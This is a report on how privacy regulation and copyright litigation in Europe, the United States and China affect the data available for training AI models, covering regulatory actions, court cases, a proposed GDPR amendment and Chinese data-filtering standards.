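Regulators have publicly acted against several large developers. In most of these cases the company changed its notices, made it easier to object, and carried on.

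**Italy and ChatGPT.** At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. One of its objections was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the service to Italian users. It reopened the service on 28 April without rebuilding the underlying models, after it had explained its training data more fully, created a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data, and added an age check.

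In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without first identifying a lawful basis, and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Nobody has published a figure for the data OpenAI left out because of the case. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for a month under an earlier order, but there is no sign that the models lost any training data beyond that of people who objected.

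In May 2024 Meta told European users that it would start training AI on their public posts on 26 June. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta also said that upgrades to its Llama-based AI products would not reach Europe for the time being, and blamed GDPR compliance and the DPC's scrutiny.

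The pause lasted just over eleven months. In May 2025 the DPC said that Meta had improved its notices and objection form, lengthened the notice period, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. It asked Meta to report back in October on how well these changes worked. On 23 May the Cologne court refused to stop the training. It found, on a summary examination, that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder method would work as well, and that the safeguards were enough for Meta's interest to outweigh those of the people whose data it would use. Training began on 27 May.

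Meta paused in the UK at the same time as in the EU but resumed there sooner, in September 2024, although the two laws are nearly identical. Meta has not published how much text it held back or how many people objected. Facebook alone has roughly 260 million monthly users in the EU. If 200 million adults had each written 5,000 words in public, the total would be a trillion words, somewhat less than a tenth of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. The real average per person could be very different.

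However much data Meta lost, it lost it only temporarily. After the pause ended, Meta could use both old and new posts, except those of people who had objected. The models it trained during the pause had to do without these posts.

**X and Grok.** In the summer of 2024 X users noticed a setting, on by default, that let the company train its Grok model on their public posts. In August the DPC took X to the Irish High Court, using its emergency power to do so for the first time. Within days X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed from EU and EEA users between 7 May and 1 August. In September X made this commitment permanent and the DPC dropped the case.

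X is the only company in these cases that permanently gave up a defined body of text, about twelve weeks of posts. Neither X nor the DPC has said how many posts that includes, and the undertaking did not cover later ones. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had trained on Europeans' posts lawfully.

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais. It doubted that legitimate interests gave Meta a lawful basis for the training and was concerned about the use of children's data. Meta responded by pausing its generative AI tools in Brazil, as Silicon UK reported in *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*.

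The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after 59 days. Meta had agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, to give users and non-users a simpler way to object, and to leave under-18s' accounts out of training until the ANPD reached a final decision. The order concerned about 102 million active Facebook users in Brazil, by the ANPD's count, but here too nobody has published a figure for the data withheld.

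Three of these interventions mainly concerned posts on a company's own network, and Italy's lasted a month. None of them has made a developer stop using crawled web pages, the largest source of text for most models. The Cologne ruling and the EDPB's opinion have made a European ban on web crawling less likely than it looked in 2023, though the problem of sensitive data remains.

### Models that reach Europe late

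The best figures on the GDPR's effects measure how soon Europeans can use a finished model, rather than its effects on training. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's release date in the United States with its dates in the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

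The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That makes 68 cases, with a model delayed or withheld in both places counted twice. GovAI tentatively gave regulation as the main cause in 56 of them. In nine, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, especially for training on personal data, and it held back models that handle images, sound or live video more than text-only models.

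Meta stood out, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release a forthcoming multimodal version of Llama, which could work with images and sound as well as text, in the EU. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to SpaceWar, which reported that the issue was compliance with the GDPR. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* pointed out that Meta still planned to release the model in the UK, which has a similar law. GovAI thinks the EU generally lags behind the UK because EU regulators enforce more aggressively and took longer to explain how the law applies to language models.

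Europeans had to wait for the top-ranked model of the day only once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached web users in the EU 71 days after it reached Americans. European developers could still use it from the first day through Anthropic's API. Britons never had to wait for a top-ranked model.

Delays have become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the EU or the UK. GovAI's explanations include better compliance departments, a stronger commercial reason to sell everywhere and clearer guidance from regulators. The newer limits on European access come mostly from the United States. Some models, such as Claude Mythos, go only to selected organisations, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and the publicly available Fable. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be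 a bigger barrier than European regulation.

In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, said policymakers should weigh delays in access when they write and apply AI rules. The study supports that advice but provides very little evidence about training. A model that reaches Paris two months after New York is the same model in both cities, and Meta had already decided to build its multimodal Llama when it chose to withhold it from Europeans. The dataset includes no European or Chinese developers, and it cannot capture models that companies never trained or data they never collected. The study also relies on companies' public explanations, and a company unhappy with the GDPR has a reason to blame it.

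Late access can still hurt a country. If a French engineering firm gets a better coding assistant two months after its American competitor, it loses two months of use. But the delay hurts the firms that use AI and does not make any model less capable.

### The amendment now before Parliament

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI to the GDPR to reduce the uncertainty. The proposal belongs to the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. The part of the package that postponed AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026, but the part on data has moved more slowly.

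The Commission's text contains a new Article 88c, under which developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the conditions, which include using as little data as possible, being open about the use, and giving people an unconditional right to object. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that this settles little, because it helps developers with the purpose test, which was already the easy part, and they must still pass the necessity and balancing tests case by case.

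A companion clause may matter more. It would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in a training set after a developer has tried to keep it out. A company that crawls the web would then no longer face the risk that one person's diagnosis makes the whole crawl unlawful.

Member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, rejected Article 88c in April 2026. According to an analysis in *A view from Brussels*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, dropping the article would simply preserve the position under the EDPB's opinion. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that wording on legitimate interests was back in the draft by 21 May. The Council agreed its position on 21 October.

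According to the journalist Patrick Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article, numbered 88bis in the Council's text, allows developers to process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that lawful basis. The right to object applies whichever lawful basis the developer uses. Sensitive data may be in a training set only incidentally. A developer that finds some must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

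The Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But it added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. This could make it easier for a developer to buy datasets from hospitals or banks, for instance, without needing a lawful basis for them.

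Two days after the vote, noyb's *AI* (2026) called the text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It reads Article 88bis as a general permission, under which an AI company's interests would normally outweigh everyone else's, including those of people who have never been its customers or who wrote posts decades ago. It dismisses the safeguards the Council added because the GDPR already imposes them. Schrems expects Google, Meta and Microsoft to gain most, since they have the most data, and noyb adds that data collected by European firms could flow to providers in the United States or China.

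noyb and Cornelißen cannot both be right about how much survives of the balancing test. If the test remains part of the lawful basis, as Cornelißen reads the text, a regulator could still refuse a particular use, and noyb's talk of automatic permission goes too far. But noyb is right that the Council added little protection, and in one respect it offers less than the Commission did. The Commission wanted a right to object without conditions, while the Council refers to the existing right, which has conditions. Regulators might also take a statute that names AI as a hint to balance more generously.

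Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report for the German digital rights site Netzpolitik. noyb writes that the AI clause passed with Germany's support. Both accounts can be true, since Germany's reported complaints were about the lack of an impact assessment and about other parts of the package, such as the protection of trade secrets.

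The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027, after which Parliament, the Council and the Commission will negotiate a final text. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political groups were still far apart in early October. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, told a privacy conference in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation", according to Duball (2026) in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

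Even if the Council's version became law, it would not give most developers new text to train on, because they already rely on legitimate interests for scraped pages and Meta already trains on Europeans' posts. It would mainly make them more confident that their training is lawful. A start-up would know that its lawful basis was sound in principle and that a stray medical detail would not make its whole dataset unlawful, which might make it less cautious.

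## What copyright and scraping lawsuits have cost developers

Privacy regulators have mostly made developers rewrite their notices and add opt-out forms, while copyright owners have sued and, in one case, obtained $1.5 billion. These lawsuits do not depend on the lawful-basis rule, but people often cite them as evidence that democracies are cutting off their own developers' access to training data.

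A lawsuit can force a developer to pay damages or licence fees, or to remove text from its training data. Damages and fees leave it less money for staff and computers. Only removing text gives the model less to learn from, so removal bears most directly on the argument that data regulation handicaps democracies.

### What the law lets a developer copy

Building a training set requires copying, which copyright owners normally control, so developers need their permission or a legal exception.

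The American exception is fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying (especially whether it transforms the work into something new), the nature of the original, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copyright owners cannot opt out of fair use, but a developer can't be sure it applies until a judge rules.

A 2019 EU directive contains copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to find things such as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, if they have lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved the right to mine it. For online material, the owner must make that reservation in machine-readable form. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether "mining"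 includes training a chatbot.

Japan's exception, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, has been in force since 2019 and is broader. It lets anyone use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that does not involve enjoying what the work expresses, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. It has no opt-out. The UK's exception covers only non-commercial research.

### The pirated books

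Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, then cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, as was scanning the copies it had bought, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a trial over the pirated library could have ruined the company, and it settled.

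In July 2026, a judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The settlement covers far fewer than seven million books because many of the files were duplicates or books without a timely American copyright registration. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files (Twin Cities News Talk, *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement*, 2026). It does not have to withdraw or retrain any model, and it keeps the scans of the books it bought.

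Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same federal court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had also taken from pirate libraries. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. His ruling covered only those thirteen authors and left open a separate claim that Meta had passed pirated books on to others while downloading them.

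The judges disagreed about what counts as harm to the market. The writers who sued in Alsup's case feared a flood of competing books written with AI. He compared this to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will one day write competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a chatbot can produce far more competing books than a class of schoolchildren could. Lawyers call this harm market dilution. If higher courts accept it, developers will find it much harder to defend training on novels and news as fair use, but perhaps not much harder to defend training on chemistry papers.

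### Ross Intelligence and the New York Times

The first American appeal court to rule on AI training found against the developer, Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and passages from court opinions, and took many of the questions from headnotes. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, write for each case. On 29 September 2026, the court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was not fair use.

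The facts were bad for Ross, which meant to replace Westlaw, ran advertisements comparing the two, and won over some of Westlaw's customers. Its search engine was also not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions. Lawyers can therefore argue about how broadly the ruling applies. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that it applies to chatbots. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the headnotes should not have had copyright protection. Ross had already closed in early 2021, saying that the lawsuit kept it from raising money.

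A much larger case is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the courts later combined its suit with about a dozen others, including one from the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. He has since accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*) but has not yet ruled.

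OpenAI says its models learn from articles without reproducing them. Its expert searched 20 million chats and found 24 outputs that repeated an article word for word, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers reply that OpenAI infringed their copyright by copying whole articles to build a competing product, even if ChatGPT never reproduced any of their text. The US government has sided with OpenAI on training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It thinks the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

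The possible damages in the publishers' case against OpenAI are far larger than in Anthropic's. The publishers are asserting 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). American law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each registered work, so the minimum would be about $8 billion if each counted separately. At Anthropic's price of $3,000 per work, the total would be about $32 billion. Stein has already narrowed some claims and could treat many articles as parts of a single work, so the real figure might be a small fraction of either. In its original complaint, the Times also asked for the destruction of models that contain its work, which would damage a model more directly than any other remedy in these cases.

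### Munich, London and Luxembourg

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, has won twice in the Munich Regional Court. In November 2025 it beat OpenAI in a case over the song lyrics of nine well-known German artists, which ChatGPT could repeat when asked. The court held that a model that can reproduce a lyric contains a copy of it. It accepted that the text and data mining exception covers making a training dataset, but not the training itself (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

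OpenAI must stop storing the lyrics on computers in Germany, and it has appealed. Klos (2025), in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, expected the cost to be manageable.

GEMA won a second case in July 2026, against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Suno had trained the model entirely in the United States on recordings it took from YouTube by getting round the site's download restrictions. The German judges applied American law to the copying in the United States and decided that it was not fair use. They ordered Suno to stop using six musical works for training, storing them in its model, and offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. The law firm Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls this the first European ruling that training done wholly outside the EU can create liability in Germany. The judgment is not final and could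 still be overturned.

If the ruling survives, moving its computers to Texas will protect a developer less than it used to. The Munich judges also noted that listing scraped data in the EU's published training summaries does not make the scraping lawful, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

A British judge has taken nearly the opposite view of what a model contains. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in the UK, but it still argued that the model itself was an illegal copy brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument, finding that the model's parameters do not store the photographs, and left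 Getty with a narrow win over its trademarked watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of copies. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the Munich judges in the Suno case directly contradicted her reasoning when they compared a model to a compressed music file.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle much of this for member states. Its first case on generative AI began when a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google because Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed that it leave the questions about training unanswered, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) nonetheless reports his view that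 the mining exception generally allows training on protected works.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot* (2026) focuses on the other half of the adviser's opinion, which says that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it fetches an article and reuses its wording in an answer. That affects what Google can show users today and has little to do with what its models learn from. The Wikimedia Foundation makes much the same distinction.

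The Court does not have to follow the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), in which he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the Court agrees with him about training, the Munich court's narrow reading of the exception will be hard to defend, though its finding about memorised lyrics might survive. European developers would then have a firmer right to train on the open web than American developers have today, except on pages whose owners have opted out.

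### Licences and the Reddit case

Developers have also paid for text without being ordered to. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the *Journal*'s owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Later that year Microsoft offered $5,000 a title, shared between author and publisher, for a three-year licence to some HarperCollins books. In 2025 Amazon reportedly agreed to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

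Some of these payments buy protection from a lawsuit, and some buy things a crawler can't easily get, such as archives, a steady feed of new posts, or the right to show articles in answers, so they are a poor guide to the value of the text for training alone. It is also unclear how freely the sellers negotiate. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion and finds no source for 18 of them. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, and he says no competition authority has found that they can.

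Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it took content that Google pays to use. Reddit says Anthropic's crawlers visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit's users own the copyright in their comments, so Reddit relied on its user agreement and on state law against interfering with other people's property. Anthropic disputes the claims and moved the case to federal court, arguing that they were really about copyright. Federal copyright law can override state claims that amount to complaints about copying. If courts accept Reddit's theory, a website could use its terms of service to forbid copying that fair use allows.

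### How large the bill is

Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025. Its annualized revenue had passed $5 billion the month before, so the settlement equaled between three and four months of sales. That is a heavy cost, but Anthropic also raised $13 billion from investors in September, and in November it committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. The settlement is 5% of that commitment, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown several times over.

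Licence fees are smaller still for the largest companies. Spread over five years, the News Corp agreement costs OpenAI about $50 million a year, or roughly 0.4% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

Small companies can't absorb costs on this scale. Ross went out of business because of a lawsuit over a few thousand headnotes, years before any court decided whether it could use them. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), written by copyright scholars for the Like Company case, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals supply the AI. Licensing rules meant to protect European authors could then leave Europe with fewer developers of its own.

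Court orders have removed very little text from training sets. Anthropic must give up its pirated files but may continue training on purchased copies of the same books. OpenAI must address the lyrics of nine artists, and Suno must address six musical works. These amounts are negligible next to the roughly 15 trillion tokens in a large pretraining run. The lawsuits may have removed more text indirectly, though no judgment records how much, since some developers have presumably become more careful and many publishers responded to AI by blocking crawlers.

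### How Chinese courts have ruled

Chinese law does not allow developers to ignore copyright, contrary to what OpenAI assumes in its argument. China's Copyright Act has a closed list of exceptions, with none for text and data mining, so on paper it is stricter than the law in the United States, the EU or Japan. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI also require developers to use lawfully sourced training data and respect intellectual property.

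Court rulings have been more lenient than the statute. The best-known concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found a company liable because its service generated pictures that closely resembled him. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and ordered the company to prevent such pictures in future. It declined to order Ultraman's removal from the training data, because the company had used another firm's model and had done no training itself.

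A Hangzhou court awarded 30,000 yuan in a similar case about a platform where users shared small add-on models trained on pictures of Ultraman, and an appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024. The judges said courts should be fairly tolerant of the training stage and stricter about what a model produces. In their view, using works to learn general patterns could be acceptable if the developer did not aim to reproduce a work's original expression and did not unreasonably harm its owner.

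This is close to the position of Alsup and Szpunar, and the judges reached it without a statutory exception to apply. Neither ruling held that a developer may train a large language model on books or news without permission, and Chinese courts do not treat earlier decisions as binding in the way American courts do. A developer in Hangzhou therefore has no more legal certainty than one in San Francisco.

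The clearer difference is in the size of the risk. When an owner can't prove its losses, Chinese courts can award at most 5 million yuan, about $700,000. Per character, the awards in the Ultraman cases were of the same order as the $3,000 a book that Anthropic is paying. But American law lets lawyers combine hundreds of thousands of works in one class action, which is how Anthropic's bill reached $1.5 billion. Each of the Chinese cases involved a single rights holder.

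Chinese developers have used pirated books too. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its DeepSeek-VL model lists 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. This has not led to comparable legal costs. OpenAI is therefore probably right that Chinese companies have much the same material at less legal risk, although selling abroad exposes them to some of that risk. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese developer MiniMax in California over its video generator.

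### Whether losing fair use would decide the race

The companies that were sued had other ways to get the books, which is one reply to OpenAI's warning that the race would be over without fair use. Anthropic bought copies. Buying and scanning all 482,000 books in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million at $20 a book, which is only a guess at the price of a second-hand copy and its scanning, and would have left Anthropic with nothing to settle. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to a pirate library. Chhabria called the idea that rulings against the companies would stop the technology "ridiculous", because companies that expect their products to earn billions or trillions of dollars could pay for the works they need.

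The reply is weaker than it looks, though, because buying a book does not give the buyer the right to copy it. Alsup allowed Anthropic to scan the books it bought and train on them because he thought both were fair use. If the Supreme Court decided that training is not fair use, Anthropic would need licences to train even on books it had bought lawfully, and only Chhabria's answer would remain.

Licensing is plausible for books. At $5,000 a title, the price Microsoft offered, the 482,000 books in the settlement would cost about $2.4 billion, which the richest developers could afford. Licensing works much less well for the open web. A large pretraining set holds about as much text as a hundred million novels, which would cost $300 billion at $3,000 each, though the Reddit agreement suggests that bulk web text sells for a tiny fraction of that price. But a developer can license Reddit's text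 through one contract with one seller, while much of the web belongs to people who have never thought about licensing it and whom a developer could not find. The same difficulty rules out consent under the GDPR.

No American court has eliminated fair use for AI training. If developers did lose it completely, they would lose access to text, mostly from the web, and the companies rich enough to license that text would gain an advantage. Developers could still train in Japan, or in the EU on pages whose owners have not opted out, unless courts elsewhere adopt the Munich judges' approach and follow the copying across borders.

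## What Chinese developers may use and what the state supplies

Chinese developers probably run less legal risk than American ones when they copy books, but when they use personal data they have to follow the PIPL and a set of rules written for generative AI. The Chinese government also supplies data. It tells ministries, local governments and state firms to build datasets for training AI, and it publishes very large totals for these datasets.

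### Legal grounds for using personal data

Article 13 of the PIPL, as Creemers and Webster translate it in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), allows an organisation to use personal information in seven circumstances:

- the person consents
- a contract with the person, or the management of staff, requires it
- the organisation has a statutory duty to fulfil
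- a public health incident or other emergency threatens life, health or property
- the organisation is reporting news or doing similar work in the public interest, within a reasonable scope
- the person has made the information public, or someone else has lawfully disclosed it, and the use stays within a reasonable scope
- another law or administrative regulation allows it

The PIPL's list of lawful bases has no equivalent of legitimate interests. This makes the law stricter on paper than the GDPR for information that people have not made public. A company that wants to train on what people type to its chatbot has to get their consent, and can't instead weigh its interests against theirs and offer an opt-out. It also has to ask again if its purpose changes, and keep serving people who refuse unless the service can't work without the data.

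The PIPL is looser than the GDPR on scraped web pages. If a developer in Hangzhou copies the newspaper page about the dentist in Porto, Article 27 lets the developer use it within a reasonable scope because the newspaper published it lawfully. The developer has to stop if the dentist clearly refuses, and it needs consent only if the use would have a major influence on the dentist's rights. Under the GDPR, a developer would have to show that it needs the page and that its interest outweighs the dentist's.

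The PIPL doesn't define "reasonable scope", so a strict regulator could decide that copying billions of pages for a commercial product goes beyond it. The law also requires a person's separate consent for the use of sensitive information, which includes health, religious belief, biometrics, bank accounts, location and all personal information about children under 14. It is unclear whether a developer still needs that consent when patients have posted their own diagnoses on a public forum. European developers have much the same problem with the GDPR's rules on sensitive data.

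The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies added rules for chatbots and similar services in August 2023. Article 7 of these interim measures requires developers to take their data from legitimate sources, respect intellectual property, and work to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse, according to the translation published by the digital law database CYRILLA. If the data include personal information, the developer must have the person's consent or meet another condition in Chinese law. ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a separate translation, also presents consent as one of the options. Because consent is not the only option, developers can rely on the PIPL's allowance for published information.

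Regulators had softened the measures since their first draft in April 2023. That draft made companies responsible for the legitimacy of their training data sources, but the final version drops this wording, as the Library of Congress (2023) noted. It also drops a clause on fines, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). Regulators can still fine companies under other statutes, including the PIPL, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of a year's turnover. They can also require a company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that develops a model without launching a public service there has only the older laws to follow.

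### What developers have to filter out

A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654, turns these general duties into tests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, but its introduction says that it supports the registration of AI services, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

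The standard lists 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" content to keep out of training data. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, obscenity and harmful false information. The others are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and seven violations of individual rights, including misusing personal information.

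Before collecting from a source, which can be a website, a data supplier or a whole open dataset, a developer has to check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is on the list, the developer may not use that source at all. It also has to check again after collection. A Taiwanese news site that often criticises the Communist Party could fail the first check. If one in fifteen sampled articles (about 7%) counted as harming the national image, a developer would have to drop the entire site, including its recipes and football reports.

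Developers then have to filter everything they keep, using keywords, automatic classifiers and human spot checks. Reviewers examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. An automated check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what it covers must be clean. Developers also have to use several sources for each language and combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard sets no ratio, and it counts data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign.

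Developers in democracies have no comparable duty to remove political criticism. Removing it probably weakens a Chinese model only slightly in mathematics or programming, where there is little of it to remove, and more in recent Chinese history or journalism.

The standard's privacy rules look demanding. Developers may not collect pages that a site has closed through robots.txt, or personal information whose owner has refused permission. They need a record of authorisation before training on what users type, and users must be able to switch off such training in no more than four clicks. In CSET's translation, the clause on personal information calls for consent "and" compliance with other legal conditions, where the 2023 measures use "or". Read literally, the "and" would rule out crawling the web, but a recommended standard cannot override the PIPL.

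The suggested audit is much less strict. For data a developer collected itself, the assessor draws 1,000 items to check that collection records exist, then examines 100 of them for material that someone had forbidden the developer to collect. The developer fails if the assessor finds a single forbidden item. But if 1% of the collection were forbidden, a random sample of 100 would contain none of it about 37% of the time. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 1% is 150 billion tokens, or roughly a million novels.

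### How strictly regulators enforce the rules

Regulators enforce the rules mainly when a product launches. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the chatbot to the public. The assessment covers training data, but much of it concerns the model's answers. Under GB/T 45654, at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of the listed risks, and the model must refuse a prepared set of questions, some of them political.

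CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The actions that the authorities have made public mostly concern apps and their content. In April 2025 the CAC opened a campaign against the misuse of AI, including careless management of training data, and by June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products. In May the police-run cybersecurity notification centre named the chatbot apps of Moonshot and Zhipu, another leading developer, for collecting more personal information than they should, but neither complaint was about training.

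Chinese regulators do not appear to have announced a penalty against any developer for training a model on personal data without a legal basis. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI for this, though a court annulled the fine. Chinese authorities often settle matters with companies privately, so the public record may understate the pressure on developers. When DeepSeek published an account of its training data in September 2025, the South China Morning Post noted that Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry.

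Where a company is based may also matter. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), Cory, a trade and technology analyst, cites research showing that the CAC's city branches have to promote the digital economy, enforce regulations and maintain political control, and that branches within one province prioritise these tasks differently. A city that wants its own AI champion has little reason to examine that company's web crawl closely. Cory also says the CAC has sharpened its enforcement, but his example is the fashion house Dior, which the regulator penalised in 2025 for sending customers' data to its French parent company without approval.

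An opinion article published in the Chinese outlet Caixin Global in August 2026 calls for tougher enforcement and for consent requests that users can understand. It came out while the CAC was consulting on draft rules for companies that handle personal information on a large scale.

### Data as a factor of production

While regulators were tightening control of private companies' data, other parts of the government were trying to put more data to use. In April 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. This meant the state would build a market for data, with rules on who may hold, use and sell it.

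The National Data Administration, set up in 2023 under the state planning agency, runs this effort. Its director, Liu Liehong, came from the CAC. Cory quotes an analyst who says the CAC keeps responsibility for security while the new agency takes on development. Cory adds that security takes priority when the two conflict.

The most visible part of the market is its data exchanges, which are marketplaces supervised by the state. Companies, ministries and state firms list datasets, registered buyers search the listings, and other firms offer to clean the data, value it or check that it complies with the law. The exchange verifies both sides and logs the sale. Guiyang, in southwestern China, opened the first exchange in the mid-2010s, and dozens of others followed. The staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that the four exchanges with 2023 figures (Shenzhen,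 Guiyang, Beijing and Shanghai) handled about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in trades that year.

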